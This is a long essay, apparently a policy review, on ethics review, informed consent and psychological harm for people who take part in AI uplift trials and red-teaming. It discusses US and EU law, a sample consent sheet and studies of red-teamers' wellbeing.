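Nobody seems to have tested the law's reach in court. In 2014 Grimmelmann, who then taught at the University of Maryland, complained to the state's Attorney General about experiments that Facebook and the dating site OkCupid had run on their users. CBS News' *Md. To Review OKCupid, Facebook Consumer Studies* reported that the Attorney General promised to review the allegations. A Facebook spokesman told Witte (2014), an Associated Press reporter, that the company did not believe the law applied to its research. No published ruling appears to have followed.

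Maryland copies the federal definitions of research and human subject, as FindLaw's *Maryland Code, Health-General § 13-2001* shows. A company can therefore argue that its study was not research because it was meant to improve a product, not to produce generalizable knowledge. Techdirt's *Law Professor Claims Any Internet Company 'Research' On Users Without Review Board* makes this argument for Facebook. It also warns that, on Grimmelmann's reading of the law, a website would need a board's approval to compare two headlines, and a drinks company would need it to run a taste test.

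Those examples show the risk of a loosely worded law. They are less relevant to the Facebook experiment, which tested a theory about human emotion and was published in a scientific journal. An uplift trial in biology would be even harder to describe as product improvement.

Under the 2005 text in Justia's *Maryland Health*, Maryland's Attorney General can ask a court to stop unlawful research, but may not duplicate a federal agency's work or sue after a federal agency has decided that an investigation is not warranted.

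Journals and conferences can require ethics review from companies in every state. According to *Exploring Ethics*, an article on digital health companies, peer-reviewed journals typically require an ethics board's review as a condition of publication, even when the law does not. This gives companies that want scientific credit a strong reason to seek review. It does not affect companies that keep their results private or publish them themselves, and AI developers report much of their safety testing in system cards, which they release with new models without vetting by a journal editor. Editors also see a study too late to protect its participants. PNAS could have rejected the Facebook paper, but the experiment had ended more than two years earlier.

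### Who reviewed the AI studies

Some organisations seek review without a clear legal duty. Active Site, the group in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that ran Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial, submitted its protocol and every amendment to Advarra, a commercial IRB. Commercial boards review research for a fee, mostly for clients without their own board. The trial's funders included the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, and Sentinel Bio, which funds work on biosecurity. If all the funding was private, the Common Rule probably did not require the review.

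Los Alamos National Laboratory had less choice about ethics review, because it belongs to the Department of Energy and paid for its study from its own research programme. *The science behind human-AI interactions in biological research* (Los Alamos National Laboratory, 2025) describes the study, in which non-experts used AI guidance to engineer bacteria that produce insulin. OpenAI supplied the models and advice on how they work, and the laboratory's Human Subjects Research Review Board approved the study. OpenAI would not have needed this kind of review if it had run the study alone with its own money.

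British law requires ethics review for some kinds of research, such as drug trials, but not for all research on people, so universities and funders impose most of the requirements. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI systems, used three reviewers for its study of political persuasion by chatbots.

| Study | Who ran it | Who reviewed it |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional contagion on Facebook | Facebook, with two Cornell researchers | Facebook, apparently, by an internal process; Cornell's board found that no review was required |
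| Novices in a biology laboratory (Hong and colleagues) | Active Site | Advarra, a commercial board |
| Novices engineering bacteria (Los Alamos National Laboratory) | Los Alamos, with OpenAI | The laboratory's own board |
| Political persuasion by chatbots | AISI, with university researchers | An Oxford committee, AISI's internal research assurance board and MIT's committee |
| People and AI in cyber defence (*Bounded Reasoning*) | University researchers | Rutgers University's board, by expedited review |

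The table probably overstates how common ethics review is in the field. Researchers who publish with an ethics statement are the most likely to have sought review, and outsiders can learn little from their papers about the tests that developers run on staff and contractors and never write up.

An outside reviewer is not necessarily more independent than an internal one. A client chooses and pays a commercial board, and can take its next study elsewhere if the board proves difficult. A university's board reviews work that brings the university grants and prestige. To limit such conflicts, the Common Rule requires a board to include a member from outside the institution and bars members from reviewing studies in which they have a conflicting interest, but these rules do not bind a company that sets up a committee voluntarily.

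Google DeepMind has a standing Human Behavioural Research Ethics Committee, and its researchers cite the committee's review in papers on experiments with people. An internal committee can know the technology well and answer quickly. How much it protects participants depends on whether it has outside members, whether it can stop a project that senior managers want, and whether anyone outside the company can see its decisions.

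There is little evidence that Facebook's internal review in 2012 met any of these points. Fiske could say only that the company seemed to have reviewed the experiment "in some unspecified way", and Kramer said after the outcry that he and his colleagues had been improving their review practices since the experiment.

Companies can also use in-house review to keep track of all the research their employees are doing on users. AcaWiki's *The Law and Ethics of Experiments on Social Media Users*, a summary of Grimmelmann's article, describes his proposal that social media companies set up their own boards partly for this reason. In a large company, this is useful even if the board rarely rejects a study, because managers can't protect people in experiments they don't know about.

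### Testing outside the laboratory under the EU AI Act

The European Union's rules depend on the AI system being tested, so they also cover privately funded tests. Article 60 of the EU AI Act lets a company test certain high-risk systems in real-world conditions before putting them on the market. The company must first get its testing plan approved by the national market surveillance authority, which enforces product rules. If the authority does not respond within 30 days, the company may treat the plan as approved, unless national law requires explicit approval. A test can last up to six months and can be extended once for another six. Qualified people must oversee it, and the company must be able to reverse or disregard the system's predictions, recommendations and decisions.

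Article 61 sets out the consent that participants must give beforehand. The company has to tell them, clearly and concisely:

- the purpose of the test and any inconvenience it may cause them;
- the conditions of the test, including how long it will last;
- their right to refuse or to leave at any time without giving a reason;
- how to ask for the system's output to be reversed or disregarded;
- the test's identification number and whom to contact.

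The company must date and document the consent and give participants a copy. Participants who leave can also demand that the company delete their personal data. Police can test without consent if asking for it would make the test impossible, but only if the test does not harm participants and the testers delete participants' personal data afterwards.

These articles cover few of the studies in the table. The 2024 text of Article 60 applies to systems in Annex III, a list of sensitive uses such as hiring, exam marking, credit scoring and policing. A general-purpose chatbot is not on the list merely because someone could misuse it, and the Act defines real-world testing as testing outside a laboratory. Article 60 would not cover a trial like Active Site's for both reasons. Persuasion studies are a closer case, because the list includes systems intended to influence how people vote. A company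 that tested a campaign chatbot on real voters could well need an approved plan and the voters' consent. A university that built a similar chatbot purely for research would have a good argument that the Act's exemption for scientific research covers it.

Articles 60 and 61 were due to apply from 2 August 2026, the Act's general start date. Amendments that year postponed the main duties on high-risk systems to December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Those duties are in a different chapter of the Act, so the testing rules in Articles 60 and 61 appear to have kept their original date. The European Commission's proposal for the amendments also included extending Article 60 to AI in some regulated products, such as medical devices.

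A market surveillance authority, rather than an ethics committee, approves tests under Article 60, though any ethics review that other European or national law requires still applies. Volunteers have a right to informed consent, but the test may not have been reviewed by a body whose main job is to protect them.

### Should private developers have to seek review?

The argument for requiring companies to submit to ethics review is that participants face the same risks whoever pays for the study. A novice who splashes cells in her eye is in the same danger whether a company or the government bought them. Defenders of the current law can reply that the Common Rule is a condition on public funds, and that Congress never had to decide whether private research was safe. That explains why the law leaves a gap but does not justify it, and Maryland's law shows that a legislature can try to close it.

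The argument also depends on the premise that people who want a study to go ahead should not be the only ones to judge its risks to others. American law already applies this principle to federally funded academics, whose careers depend on their results. An AI developer close to a release has at least as much at stake. In *Protecting human research participants in the age of big data*, Fiske and Hauser describe commercial experiments as everywhere and invisible, with no protection for participants beyond agreements they typically have not read.

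It is harder to show that voluntary review misses the studies that need it most. Active Site sought review for a trial with real physical risks, which suggests that some private organisations behave well without being compelled to. But organisations that expect awkward questions have the strongest reason to avoid review, and nobody outside the companies can count the tests that went without it. SACHRP's successor has taken up the topic of research without federal funding, so whether such research should require review is at least an open question in Washington.

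The remaining premise, that review prevents enough harm to justify the burden it imposes, has the least evidence. The Facebook experiment changed people's language so slightly that it is hard to point to anyone it injured. But according to AcaWiki's summary, Grimmelmann complained that Facebook experimented on minors without telling their parents, which a competent board would have asked about in advance. Meyer and her co-authors, quoted by the Indiana University McKinney School of Law, feared that the attacks on the study "could have a chilling effect on valuable research", and a legal duty to undergo review could have the same effect. If a developer can avoid review by not studying people, it may release its model knowing less about what the model can do to them.

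The most practical objection is delay. A developer may have only days between finishing a model and deciding whether to release it, and a safety test can't protect anyone while it waits for a board's next meeting. Developers can avoid most of this delay by seeking approval for a protocol before the model exists. During Hong's trial, participants twice gained access to newly released models, and staff changed the rules for moving between tasks on the second day. Advarra approved the protocol and all its amendments, so a board can evidently oversee a study that changes while it is running. Lawmakers could also borrow the EU's 30-day limit, although if a board's silence counts as approval, a study could go ahead without review. For the remaining emergencies, a law could let a small panel give a provisional answer within a day or two.

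Boards may also lack the expertise to judge an AI study, and developers may not want to show an unreleased model to outsiders. The secrecy problem looks manageable, since commercial boards already review confidential trials for drug companies. Expertise is a bigger difficulty, but one board does not have to supply all of it. In Hong's trial, Advarra reviewed the protocol, while an advisory board of specialists in biosecurity, virology and national security assessed the ethical risks of publishing and authorised publication. This arrangement seems sensible, but it is less reassuring because two of the funders each had a representative on the advisory board.

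The deepest objection is that it is unfair to require ethics review for research but not for ordinary business. *Please experiment on us*, by Collins, quotes Meyer and a co-author, who point out that companies introduce new products all the time without knowing their consequences, and that people raise ethical concerns only when someone compares two versions to find out which is better. Meyer calls this the "A/B illusion". A review requirement that covers only research would penalise an AI developer for trying to learn something, because the developer could give an untested chatbot to millions of people without any ethics review but would need a board's permission to study its effect on a few hundred.

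Meyer is right about experiments whose participants encounter only what ordinary users already do, but much AI safety research does not fit that description. Hong's participants used models that had no safety classifiers and were unavailable to the public, and red-teamers spend their days looking for replies that most users never see. The usual defence of the Facebook study, that Facebook filters feeds all the time, therefore does not apply to such research.

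This suggests a narrower duty than extending the Common Rule to companies would create. That extension would also import the rule's definition of research, so companies could avoid review by claiming that a test was only meant to improve a product. A law could instead require independent review whenever a company, in order to learn something, exposes people to material or risks well beyond those its ordinary users face. It would cover uplift trials without safety classifiers, as well as weeks of red-teaming on child abuse even if the company kept only the prompts. It would not cover headline tests or taste tests. Persuasion experiments would be harder to classify, because the chatbot that changes a participant's mind in a study may be the same one that millions of people already use.

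## Informed consent when no one can say what the model will produce

Reviewers of a red-teaming study have to ask whether the red-teamers agreed to what they will read. This is hard to establish because nobody can show the red-teamers beforehand what an unreleased model will produce.

Informed consent has four parts. Disclosure means that investigators tell a person what a reasonable person would want to know before deciding. Understanding means that she grasps it. Voluntariness means that she decides without coercion or undue influence, and freedom to withdraw means that she can stop later without penalty. The first three appear in *The Belmont Report* under the headings information, comprehension and voluntariness. The Common Rule adds the fourth in its section on consent (Code of Federal Regulations, 2019), which requires investigators to tell subjects that they may refuse, or stop at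 any time, without losing any benefit they are otherwise entitled to.

People often mistake other kinds of agreement for informed consent. A job contract puts duties on both sides, so a worker who stops may lose her wages or her job, whereas consent to research creates no duty to continue. A consent form also must not waive a subject's legal rights or release investigators from liability for negligence. With terms of service, such as those Facebook relied on for its experiment, a user has to accept everything at once. A content warning provides only disclosure, which is little use to a worker who would lose a day's pay by avoiding the hate speech it warns of.

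*When Testing AI Tests Us* (Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenAI's account of its external red-teaming lists informed consent, mental health resources and fair pay among the things red-teamers need. A further question is what informed consent would consist of when the model's output is unpredictable.

### Three ways of asking

A red-teamer can consent to a range of outputs, defined by topic, maximum severity, approximate frequency and number of days, but not to particular sentences the model has yet to write. Developers can seek this consent by giving one general warning, letting her opt in to categories of harm, or asking her again as the work goes on.

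Two studies by overlapping teams show how people handle this in practice. *Locating Risk* (Qian, Shaw and colleagues, 2025) interviewed 23 task designers, the people who write and post tasks on crowdsourcing platforms. Sixteen worked in industry and seven in academia, and nine of the 23 had asked workers to write adversarial prompts. In *Worker Discretion Advised* (Qian, Suh and colleagues, 2025), 15 task designers, 11 crowdworkers and 3 platform staff criticised and redesigned mock-ups of warnings and filters in hour-long individual sessions.

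A general warning, such as "this task may contain sensitive material", takes little effort to write and stays true whatever the model produces, but it gives the red-teamer very little information. In the design sessions, one task designer took "sensitive" to mean private information about workers, while another thought of the notices about nudity, violence and drugs before films on Netflix. A task had upset one crowdworker, who supposed that its designer saw nothing sensitive in it. Some of the designers in *Locating Risk* disclosed even less. One thought an accurate description of the task was enough, and another assumed that crowdworkers had already seen the worst of the internet.

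The first of two reasons designers gave for keeping warnings vague was that clear ones would put people off. One designer predicted that most workers would turn on a filter for sensitive content if they had one, leaving too few participants. But if an accurate warning deters people, designers who used a vague one were recruiting people who would have refused if warned accurately.

The second reason was that a warning might bias the answers. This is a serious concern when researchers want a rater's spontaneous reaction, but it matters less for red-teamers, who already know what they are looking for. Under the Common Rule, a board may let investigators leave out parts of the disclosure only if the research involves no more than minimal risk and could not practicably be done otherwise, so fear of bias could not excuse a vague warning before weeks of graphic material. That limit may rarely apply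 in practice. All the academics interviewed said their boards had declared their studies exempt, which frees a study from most of the rule's consent requirements.

Opting in by category lets a participant agree to see racist abuse but refuse content about self-harm. The crowdworkers in *Worker Discretion Advised* disagreed about this approach. Three preferred to judge each task by its warning, because filters might leave them with less work. One favoured filters by category, and another did not mind losing tasks if it protected their mental health. Few could remember a platform asking what they were willing to see. One platform employee acknowledged that opt-in statements give a company "some cover".

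Category filters need someone to label the tasks reliably, which another platform employee called the main obstacle. They also need workers who know their own limits. One crowdworker did not realize that they never wanted to see people injured until a task showed them a violent fight.

Red-teamers may also see content they didn't agree to, because a category describes what they ask for and the model may answer with something else. A person who agreed to test for self-harm content could receive a description of sexual violence. Developers can reduce this risk, but not remove it, by naming the neighbouring categories and letting red-teamers close a reply without reading it.

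One platform representative suggested telling workers the odds of seeing a certain kind of content, such as 1 in 100. This is better than saying that replies "may contain" it, but it can mislead. If 1 reply in 100 is graphic and a red-teamer reads 200 replies a day, she should expect an average of two graphic replies a day. If replies are independent, her chance of seeing at least one on the first day is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87 per cent. A developer should therefore state how many graphic replies to expect over the whole job. It can estimate this from an earlier model or an automated trial run, and it should warn that the new model may be worse.

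Renewed consent is the only method that lets a red-teamer decide whether to continue based on what she has learned from the work. One of the interviewed designers asked workers halfway through a task whether they wanted to go on. The Common Rule has a related provision for longer studies, in which investigators promise, where appropriate, to tell subjects about significant new findings that may affect their willingness to continue. In red-teaming, such a finding could come on the first morning, if a colleague discovers that the model readily describes child abuse.

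However, people's reactions to this work can dull over time. One task designer worried that it is "a little numbing", and a crowdworker described getting used to it. Someone who feels less by the eighth day may agree more easily to continue, even though the work is no safer. So renewed consent can't replace a limit on hours that applies even to people who want to carry on.

These methods work best together. A developer can ask about categories at the start, give its best estimate of quantity and severity, and ask again at fixed points. The evidence is modest. Neither study measured whether any warning reduced harm, and Qian and colleagues acknowledge that their sample probably overrepresents people who have stayed in this work. They also cite social media research in which some warnings may have raised anxiety beforehand, especially among people with past trauma.

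Disclosure begins with recruitment, before anyone opens a consent form. The FDA's *Informed Consent Information Sheet*, US Food and Drug Administration guidance on clinical trials, counts advertising for participants as part of the consent process. In the composite case that opens *Locating Risk*, a worker clicks on a task called "Emotion Detection in Text Conversations", finds messages sent to a suicide hotline, and cannot sleep for days. The task's title had already misled her, though a consent form on the next page might have helped.

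Disclosure does not guarantee understanding. The Common Rule requires consent forms to begin with a short summary of the main reasons for and against taking part, in language the subject can understand, and requires that the subject have a chance to discuss it. For red-teaming, a developer could grade some replies from an older model by severity, describe each grade, and let applicants choose whether to read an example. Reading one would give applicants a much better idea of the job, but it would also expose them to the material before they had decided whether to take part.

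### When a refusal is free

A fully informed person may still agree to take part because she is afraid to refuse. Employees of the organisation running a study are the obvious example, and they seem to be participants in AI testing often.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports an uplift study by the data company Scale AI and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio. Ten people without a scientific background worked for two months on written and multiple-choice biology questions, sometimes with language models and sometimes without. Most of them were "in-person staff" on hourly pay with no bonus for good results. The paper gives this as a reason they had little incentive to use a model when it was not allowed, which is a fair point about method.

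If these people worked for one of the organisations running the study, the same arrangement weakens their consent. Someone whose employer asks her to spend two months on questions about dangerous biology has to consider how refusing would look. Gillespie and colleagues raised the same worry about employee red-teamers. Hourly pay helps in one way, because a person who stops keeps her wages for the hours she has worked, whereas a crowdworker paid only on completion could lose all her pay. But it doesn't help her if she has no other work to go back to.

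Students are in a similar position when their own teacher recruits them. If a lecturer invites her class to break a chatbot for extra credit, students may feel pressure to take part even though she threatens nobody, because they know she marks their exams, writes their references and may decide who joins her laboratory. The problem is worse in red-teaming than with an ordinary questionnaire, because a student may have to tell the person who will grade her that she can't read about suicide.

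Banning employees and students would be simple, but it would exclude people who may want the experience, and a developer's staff may be the only people with permission to use an unreleased model. The Belmont Report discusses the same dilemma for prisoners. Respect for persons seems to require that prisoners have the chance to volunteer, yet prison conditions may subtly pressure them to join research they would otherwise avoid. Employees and students are far freer than prisoners, so the case for letting them volunteer is stronger.

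For participants to be free to refuse, someone with no power over them should do the recruiting, and a teacher should not learn which students took part until she has submitted their grades. People who decline need an alternative that takes similar effort and earns the same pay or credit. Participants should also be able to refuse one topic without leaving the study, and they should not have to give a reason, since it may be private.

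An organisation can count refusals to check whether employees feel free to decline testing work. If managers have asked forty employees to test graphic content over two years and none has declined, either all of them were willing or some did not feel able to say no. Refusals are hard to keep secret in a small team, where everyone can see who is missing. A developer that can't hide refusals from managers would do better to recruit outside that team.

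### What a participant can take back

The right to withdraw is most valuable when a participant can use it early and lose little by doing so, but often she can't. One task designer in *Locating Risk* assured workers that leaving midway would not count against them, but those who left forfeited their pay. In the design sessions, a crowdworker described finishing a task that had become stressful because they saw no way to skip the worst parts. Several crowdworkers wanted to be paid for the part they had completed, and at least one designer thought this reasonable because unfinished work still gave her useful data.

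Withdrawing from a red-teaming or uplift study prevents further exposure but doesn't undo its earlier effects. A red-teamer who withdraws on the fourth day still remembers the first three, and a novice who leaves an uplift study keeps whatever the model taught her. In most survey research, by contrast, a person who withdraws leaves roughly as she came. Researchers who write "you may withdraw at any time" on a consent form without explaining this difference give participants a false impression. These lasting effects are also a reason to begin with milder material, so that people who withdraw do so before reading the worst of it.

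Data is easier to withdraw, though only for a while. The Common Rule lets subjects stop participating, but its consent section gives them no right to have earlier data deleted. Where appropriate, investigators must explain the consequences of withdrawing. If they collect identifiable private information, they must also say whether they might remove the identifiers and reuse the data in later studies without asking again.

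How much an AI developer can undo depends on what has happened to the prompts:

- While they sit in a store with a code for each red-teamer, the developer can find and delete hers.
- Once the developer has deleted the codes, it can no longer tell which prompts are hers. Anonymity protects her from exposure and at the same time ends her control.
- Once the prompts have helped to train a model, deleting the file leaves the model as it was. The sure way to remove their influence is to train again without them, which for a large model may be too expensive to do for one person. Approximate methods exist, but it is hard to verify that they have worked.
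- Once the developer has published the prompts, other people may hold copies.

A developer can be honest about the limits of withdrawal by giving participants a deadline for withdrawing their data. Until then, it keeps the codes that link participants to their data and deletes the data on request. Afterwards, it may anonymise the data, train on it and publish. A deadline two weeks after the last session would give red-teamers time to reconsider without delaying most projects for long.

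Developers may object that deleting a red-teamer's successful attack would leave other people exposed to the flaw it revealed. They can usually avoid this conflict by deleting her words and keeping a description of the weakness. She has a strong claim over a conversation in which she played an abuser, perhaps drawing on her own life, but a much weaker one over the developer's knowledge that its model fails when a user asks in a certain way.

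### Disclosures for two weeks of self-harm testing

Suppose a developer wants twenty contractors to spend ten working days trying to make an unreleased chatbot encourage self-harm. The information sheet might read as follows (the numbers are invented).

1. You will write messages as a person in distress, try to make the chatbot encourage or describe self-harm, and then rate how harmful each reply is. You will read about 60 replies a day.
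2. We do not know what this model will write. When we tested our previous model, 6 replies in 100 encouraged self-harm and 1 in 100 described it graphically. At that rate you would read about 36 replies of the first kind and 6 of the second over the two weeks. This model may be worse, and it may bring up suicide, eating disorders, abuse or violence when you have not asked about them.
3. Some people who did similar work have reported guilt, nightmares, intrusive thoughts and symptoms of post-traumatic stress. We do not know how likely these are for you, and there may be effects that nobody has foreseen.
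4. You choose which topics to work on and can change your choice every morning. You can close any reply without giving a reason. After the second and fifth days, we will describe what the team has found so far and ask whether you want to continue.
5. If you stop, we will pay you for the hours you have worked and offer you other testing at the same rate until the two weeks are over. The manager who awards future contracts will not see who stopped.
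6. You can ask us to delete your conversations until two weeks after the job ends. After that we may train models on them, and we will not be able to remove their effect. You will also remember what you have read.
7. You can talk to an independent counsellor about anything you see, and our secrecy agreement allows this. We will pay for treatment if the work harms you. Here is whom to call.

The sheet works fairly well as disclosure. Its third item is based on the effects that Pendse and colleagues collected from earlier research and press reports. They also note that red-teamers in an Anthropic study felt positively about their tasks, which the sheet could add for balance. The sheet's weakest point is the estimate in the second item, which comes from a different model. The developer should correct the figures after the second day, when it has real ones.

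Understanding is less certain. "Six graphic replies" means little to someone who has never read one, and an applicant who needs the money may skim the rest. A paid introductory session would help. She would hear examples described, then explain in her own words what would happen if she left on the third day. If she thinks she would lose her pay, she has not understood the form, even if the developer wrote it clearly.

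Voluntariness depends mainly on the fifth item, the offer of other work, because it means she doesn't have to choose between paying her rent and sleeping well. Qian and colleagues point out that a similar proposal from a platform representative assumes there are enough harmless tasks to go round. A developer that has none could pay people for some of the remaining days if they stop. The promise about the manager may also be hard to keep among twenty contractors, and a developer that can't keep it should leave it out.

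The sheet lets participants withdraw their conversations for about four weeks from the start of the job. It cannot remove their memory of those conversations, and the most any sheet could do is disclose that limit, as this one does.

US law does not clearly require this document if the developer pays for the work itself and studies only the chatbot. Writing it would cost little. Providing the alternative work and the treatment would cost more, but without them several sentences in the document would be untrue.

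### Agreeing to the unknown

A sceptic might object that a person who doesn't know what she will read can't consent to it. The law seems to give this objection some support. According to *Informed Consent*, an encyclopedia article on research with human subjects, consent is invalid in American negligence and battery law if anyone withholds information that might be material to the decision.

A developer can only withhold information it has, though, so it withholds nothing if it reports all it knows and says where its knowledge stops. It does withhold something material if it knows its model writes graphic abuse and says only "sensitive content."

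People also accept unknown risks in other settings, and nobody doubts that they have consented. A new paramedic can't know which accidents she will attend, but she knows what kind of work it is and how bad it can get. Volunteers in the first human trials of a drug take it before anyone has observed its effects in people. The Common Rule requires investigators, where appropriate, to warn subjects that a procedure may carry risks that are "currently unforeseeable", a requirement that evidently presupposes that people can consent to such procedures.

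The FDA's consent rules, set out in eCFR's *Informed Consent of Human Subjects*, treat emergency research on patients who can't respond as an exception to the consent requirement. The law therefore separates these patients from people whom nobody can fully inform, such as red-teamers.

The comparison with drug trials also shows that consent of this kind needs safeguards alongside it. Investigators in early trials usually give a low dose to a few people, watch them closely, and raise the dose only if nothing goes wrong. The volunteer relies on those precautions as much as on the consent form. A red-teamer's job is to draw out worse output, which in effect raises her own dose, so someone else has to watch for harm. The paramedic has training, colleagues and an employer who is responsible for her. A crowdworker doing a ten-minute task at home may have none of these, so the comparison does very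 little to justify a platform that shows her one line of warning and then a stream of abuse.

Red-teamers should also be freer to leave than paramedics are, because their leaving only makes the test take longer. A paramedic who walks away from a crash may leave someone to die, which is a good reason to hold her to her duty during a shift.

The sceptic is still right about some cases. Consent to "anything the model might produce" has no limits, so the red-teamer has nothing to weigh when deciding whether to agree. And a developer can't use ignorance as an excuse when it could have learned roughly what its model writes by running automated prompts for an afternoon.

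## Psychological harm to red-teamers and raters

Reading graphic abuse can harm a red-teamer even if she freely agreed to read it. She may suffer any of four kinds of harm, which differ in how long they last and what protections they require.

Passing distress is the fear, disgust or sadness that a red-teamer or rater feels during a session and shortly afterwards, and it fades without treatment. Secondary traumatic stress resembles post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), with symptoms such as intrusive images, nightmares and constant alertness, but it affects people exposed to traumatic events only through recordings or other people's accounts. Desensitisation means reacting less and less to material that was once upsetting. Moral injury is lasting distress from doing, or failing to prevent, something that violates the person's moral beliefs.

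One person can have several of these effects at once. *AURA* (Zhang, Amores and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 67 people who moderate content, label data or red-team AI systems, and interviewed 22. One interviewee felt both hardened and oversensitive. A survey respondent could no longer watch certain films and programmes involving crimes against children, and another felt less compassion than before. Becoming hardened may make the work easier to bear, but one interviewee warned that it can cloud judgement, so it may also make raters worse at their work.

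The standard American manual of mental disorders includes repeated exposure to traumatic content at work among its criteria for PTSD. Gillespie and colleagues point out that content moderators have relied on this criterion in lawsuits against their employers. It is less clear whether it covers a chatbot's description of an attack that never happened.

The kind of harm also determines what a developer has to measure. A distress score taken right after a session mostly captures passing distress, and a question about nightmares helps screen for traumatic stress. Neither would detect a red-teamer who sleeps well but has come to think less of herself.

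### Writing the abuser's part

Unlike content moderators, who read what other people have written, red-teamers have to write some of the material themselves. Gillespie and colleagues describe a red-teamer who poses as an adversary, such as a trafficker or a terrorist, invents a plan for that person to misuse the model, and judges how harmful the reply is. She may have to study real extremists first. One person Zhang and colleagues interviewed read white supremacist blogs to learn the language used there, then went through it with the rest of the team.

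The main worry is that red-teamers will come to see what they write for the job as their own act. Gillespie and colleagues quote a red-teamer's motto: "The more sinister your imagination, the better your work." Zhang and colleagues report that the better people were at making a model produce harmful output, the worse they could feel about themselves.

Pendse and colleagues support this worry with research on people who took an active part in violence. In several studies of US veterans, those who had killed in war had more symptoms of PTSD, even after the researchers controlled for exposure to violence. Slaughterhouse workers also have higher rates of depression and anxiety. These findings may not apply to red-teamers, who don't kill or harm anyone.

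A virtual-reality version of Stanley Milgram's obedience experiment comes closer to red-teaming. Slater and others asked participants to give electric shocks to a virtual learner whenever she answered a question wrongly. Participants showed physical signs of stress although they knew she was not real. The stress was weaker but persisted when the learner communicated only by text, much as a chatbot does. The experiment suggests that knowing a victim is imaginary doesn't fully protect the person who hurts her. It is weaker evidence about lasting harm, because the stress was a reaction to the session. Red-teaming conversations also often involve no victim, only a model giving advice or insults.

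Some red-teamers seem to find the work easier when someone else has written the prompts. One interviewee liked working from a prepared list because it let them think, "I didn't come up with this." If writing the prompts causes the distress, a developer could reduce it considerably by supplying prompts for the worst topics. But a prepared list contains only attacks that someone has already thought of.

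Writing harmful prompts may also protect people. A red-teamer usually knows what she is trying to elicit and can steer away from it, while a moderator doesn't know what the next item in the queue contains. It is a reasonable guess that writing is worse than reading, but nobody seems to have compared people who write harmful prompts with people who only read the results.

### What actors and war photographers can teach

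Pendse and colleagues make the fullest case for protecting red-teamers by comparing parts of the job with four other professions. Playing a malicious user resembles acting, and some actors who played patients with depression or cancer for medical trainees began to have similar symptoms themselves. Imagining what abusers might do next is like the work of therapists, who may become emotionally exhausted by constant exposure to other people's suffering. Recording harmful output is like war photography, since both require looking closely at terrible things to document them. Repeating these tasks day after day resembles content moderation.

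Each profession also has ways of coping. Actors "de-role" after a performance by doing something that marks the boundary between themselves and the character. Social work researchers recommend that managers vary the cases each person handles. Photographers and journalists treat traumatic images as harmful in high doses, and watch for signs of overexposure, such as drinking more or missing deadlines. Moderators turn off the sound or shrink the picture. Pendse and colleagues conclude that employers should provide mental health support for red-teamers as a matter of workplace safety, just as a fire service provides protective clothing.

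The argument relies on analogies and earlier reports, with no new measurements, and the analogies are uneven. A war photographer sees real people die. An actor may play the same part for months, with her whole body, before an audience, whereas a red-teamer may play a racist for ten minutes and a fraudster for the next ten. The comparisons can suggest what might go wrong and what might help, but they can't show how many red-teamers are suffering.

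For evidence about red-teamers, Pendse and colleagues rely heavily on *AURA* and a newspaper essay by two people who had done red-teaming. Only 9 of the 67 *AURA* survey respondents and 7 of the 22 interviewees did any red-teaming, and most of them also did other content work. Some individuals probably have the nightmares and intrusive thoughts that Pendse and colleagues list, but these were rare across the whole survey, averaging 2.56 on a seven-point scale, and average sleep quality was between "fair" and "good".

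Those averages may make the work look less harmful than it is. Zhang and colleagues found respondents through companies and personal referrals, so people who had quit because of the work were less likely to take part. The red-teamers also spent a median of only 15 hours a week on such content, while 41 of the 67 respondents spent 30 to 40 hours.

### Two attempts to measure the effects

In *The Human Factor in AI Red Teaming*, a 2024 workshop proposal, Zhang and colleagues observed that few studies, if any, had examined red-teaming itself. An early, partial exception was Anthropic's *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022), for which Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues collected 38,961 attacks on language models from 324 American crowdworkers. The team worried about harming these workers, so it consulted content moderation specialists, warned the workers about the content, and let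 them choose topics they could tolerate.

At each turn the crowdworker saw two replies and picked the more harmful one. This doubled her chances of finding a fault, but she also had to read two replies instead of one and compare them.

In a follow-up task, reviewers read 1,000 of the conversations and judged how successful the attacks were. They could preview the harmful text and skip a conversation, and they shared a Slack group with each other and the researchers. After ten tasks, each reviewer received an optional survey about how often they had felt various positive and negative emotions. They generally reported low levels of negative emotion and higher levels of positive emotion. Ganguli and colleagues also say, based on surveys and informal feedback, that the red-teamers enjoyed the work.

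These results are good evidence that red-teaming need not be miserable, but weaker evidence that it is safe. Ganguli's team designed its own survey of the reviewers, and a reviewer who hated the work could leave before the tenth task or ignore the questions. People who want more work from a client also have a reason to answer positively. About 50 people produced some 80 per cent of the attacks, so an average across all the red-teamers could hide the effect on this small group.

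In *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping*, Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026) took measurements before and after participants did red-teaming. They recruited 20 students and graduates of South Korean universities outside Seoul, a group many Koreans regard as inferior to graduates of Seoul's prestigious universities. Each participant had a 20-minute introduction, then spent 45 minutes trying to make a commercial chatbot produce stereotypes about people like them. The researchers offered prompt templates, such as asking the chatbot to play a prejudiced interviewer.

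Participants made 82 attempts and judged 52 of them successful. They filled in psychological scales immediately before and after the task. The table gives the average change divided by the standard deviation of the changes (Cohen's d), and the probability of a change at least that large if the task had no effect (p).

| Measure | Change | Cohen's d | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distress at that moment, from 0 to 100 | Rose | 1.08 | below 0.001 |
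| Negative emotions | Rose | 1.00 | below 0.001 |
| Awareness of stigma against their group | Rose | 0.71 | 0.005 |
| Regard for their group (collective self-esteem) | Fell | 0.47 | 0.049 |
| Individual self-esteem | No significant change | – | 0.241 |
| Positive emotions | No significant change | – | 0.708 |

The rise in distress is hard to dismiss. The evidence for a fall in collective self-esteem is weaker, because six tests have a fair chance of producing one p-value just under 0.05 by luck. A simple correction for six tests would require a p-value below about 0.008, which the first three results meet and the fourth does not.

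Five participants reacted badly enough that the researchers recommended follow-up support. Reported reactions included a pounding heart, shame, and a feeling that the future might not turn out well. Some took the chatbot's insults as a summary of what society secretly thinks of them. One said that because the model had learned from so many people's writing, "it feels like the whole world is speaking to me". The stereotypes therefore hurt more than one stranger's opinion might have.

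One participant felt ashamed even though all their attacks failed, because they had to keep presenting themselves as inferior to try to get the chatbot to agree. This is only one person's experience, but it supports the idea that writing the prompts can hurt red-teamers even if the model never produces anything harmful.

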